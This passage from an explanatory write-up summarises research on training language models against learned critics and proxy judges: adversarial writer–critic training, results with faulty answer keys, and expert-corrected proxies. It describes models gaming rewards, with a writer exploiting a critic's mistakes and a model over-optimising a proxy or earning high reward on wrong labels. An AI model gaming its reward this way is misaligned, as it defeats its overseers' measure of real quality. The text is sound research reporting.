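4. The critic earns 1 for picking correctly and about half a point for a tie. The writer earns 1 if the critic mistakes its answer for the expert's, and 0.6 for a tie.
5. GRPO updates the model on both roles together. Half of the critic's pairs come from a store of earlier answers.

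The store stops the writer from cycling through tricks that the critic has forgotten. Without it, the critic's reward fluctuated widely after about 300 steps, and the critic eventually rated every comparison a tie.

The training sets were large. The experts were GPT-5 for Countdown, a puzzle that involves combining four numbers to make 24, and published poets for the poems. The poetry figures are the percentage of comparisons in which GPT-5 preferred the model's poem to the original.

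| Task and model size | Examples in the dataset | SFT | RARO | Reinforcement learning with a checker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Countdown, 1.5 billion weights | 131,000 | 40.7 | 54.4 | 57.7 |
| Mathematics, 7 billion weights | 103,000 | 42.3 | 57.5 | 66.2 |
| Poetry, 7 billion weights | 40,000 | 5.9 | 25.0 | none available |

The results on Countdown and mathematics show that a learned critic can replace much of what a checker provides. Poetry is the task closest to email, but the judge assessed literary quality and whether the poem followed the prompt, not whether it sounded like a particular poet. Training was also less stable on poetry, where the rewards of both writer and critic fluctuated. Cai and colleagues compare this to training image generators against a critic, where a powerful critic can overfit to passing quirks.

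If the program kept the same batch of 1,024 attempts with only seven emails, each email would appear about 146 times per step as the expert's answer. The critic could soon recognise all seven by their contents, such as "Tom" and "Friday", without learning anything about the author's style. Every attempt by the writer would then lose, so all the rewards would be zero and GRPO would have no differences to learn from. The writer could win again only by copying the emails. More training wouldn't fix this, because Cai and colleagues derive their method from the same target as SFT, a model that makes the demonstrations as probable as possible.

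Keeping the critic's weights fixed and putting the emails in its prompt would avoid this kind of memorisation. But the critic would make mistakes, and the writer could learn to exploit them in training.

### Learning from a faulty reward

Wang and colleagues tested how much the reward's accuracy matters by changing the answer key for their single problem. The problem was about wind pressure on a sail, and its correct answer is 12.7.

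| Answer key | MATH500 after training (%) |
|---|---|
| 12.8, the original key | 74.8 |
| 12.7, the correct answer | 73.4 |
| 4, a wrong answer the model sometimes gives | 57.0 |
| 929725, an answer it never gives | 64.4 |

A small error did no harm. A wrong answer key did more damage when the model could match it, because the model was then rewarded for wrong answers.

A high reward during training therefore doesn't prove that training is going well. In *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026), a model trained entirely on wrong labels earned about two and a half times as much reward as one trained on correct labels. According to the paper, the wrong labels were easy to satisfy because they matched errors the model already tended to make. The output of the model trained on wrong labels also became less varied sooner. A judge with the same preferences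 as the chat model could have a similar effect on emails, giving high scores to the stock style that training is supposed to remove.

### Correcting the reward with an expert's comments

In *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback*, Ye and Benton (2026) tried to keep a model's reward accurate using as little expert time as possible. An inexpensive judge, called the proxy, scores every attempt, while the expert reads and comments on only a few. Training continues until the expert's scores start to fall while the proxy's keep rising, a problem called over-optimisation. The expert then comments on fresh attempts, the researchers update the proxy, and training resumes.

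They tested this by training Qwen3-8B to write short stories and Claude Haiku 4.5 to plan experiments in AI alignment research. The proxy was a copy of the model being trained, and a stronger Claude model played the expert. Training directly on the expert's scores set the upper limit and required on the order of 100,000 scores. The table gives the share of the possible improvement that each proxy achieved, with the reduction in expert judgements in brackets.

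| Proxy | Qwen3-8B, stories | Haiku 4.5, research plans |
|---|---|---|
| Grading prompt, never updated | 8% | 39% |
| Rubric written from the expert's comments | up to 35% (50 times fewer) | about 35% (30 times fewer) |
| Fine-tuned on the expert's comments, smaller sets | about 80% (up to 20 times fewer) | 100% (10 times fewer) |
| Fine-tuned on the expert's comments, largest set | 100% (3 times fewer) | 100% |

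They also tried few-shot prompting, putting five of the expert's graded examples in the proxy's prompt. It was largely ineffective in both settings, and over-optimisation set in sooner than with rubrics, even when the few-shot proxy had agreed well with the expert at the start. One possible reason is that five graded stories fit many rules, as seven emails do, so the model in training can find stories that satisfy the wrong rule. A rubric spells out more of the rule. Giving the proxy two graded stories for each story prompt worked better for Qwen3-8B, recovering about 35%, the same as the rubrics, but it didn't help Haiku.

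In the TICL experiments, where the model was writing, descriptions of a style worked much worse than examples of it. That may not hold here, because the model was judging. A proxy for emails could use both a rubric and the emails themselves, although Ye and Benton didn't test that combination.

The expert's comments were more useful than the scores. A proxy that learned only from the scores was over-optimised within 200 steps of every update. For Qwen3-8B, a proxy that learned only from the comments recovered about 80%, as much as one that learned from both.

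The expert in these tests was a language model, which may be more consistent than a person, and Ye and Benton ran each method only once or twice. The savings are also relative to a very large number of expert judgements. Each rubric drew on only ten graded examples, but the Qwen3-8B run used about 3,000 expert judgements, mostly to choose between rubrics and to detect when training had gone too far. At two minutes each, those judgements would take a person about 100 hours, enough time to write several hundred more emails.
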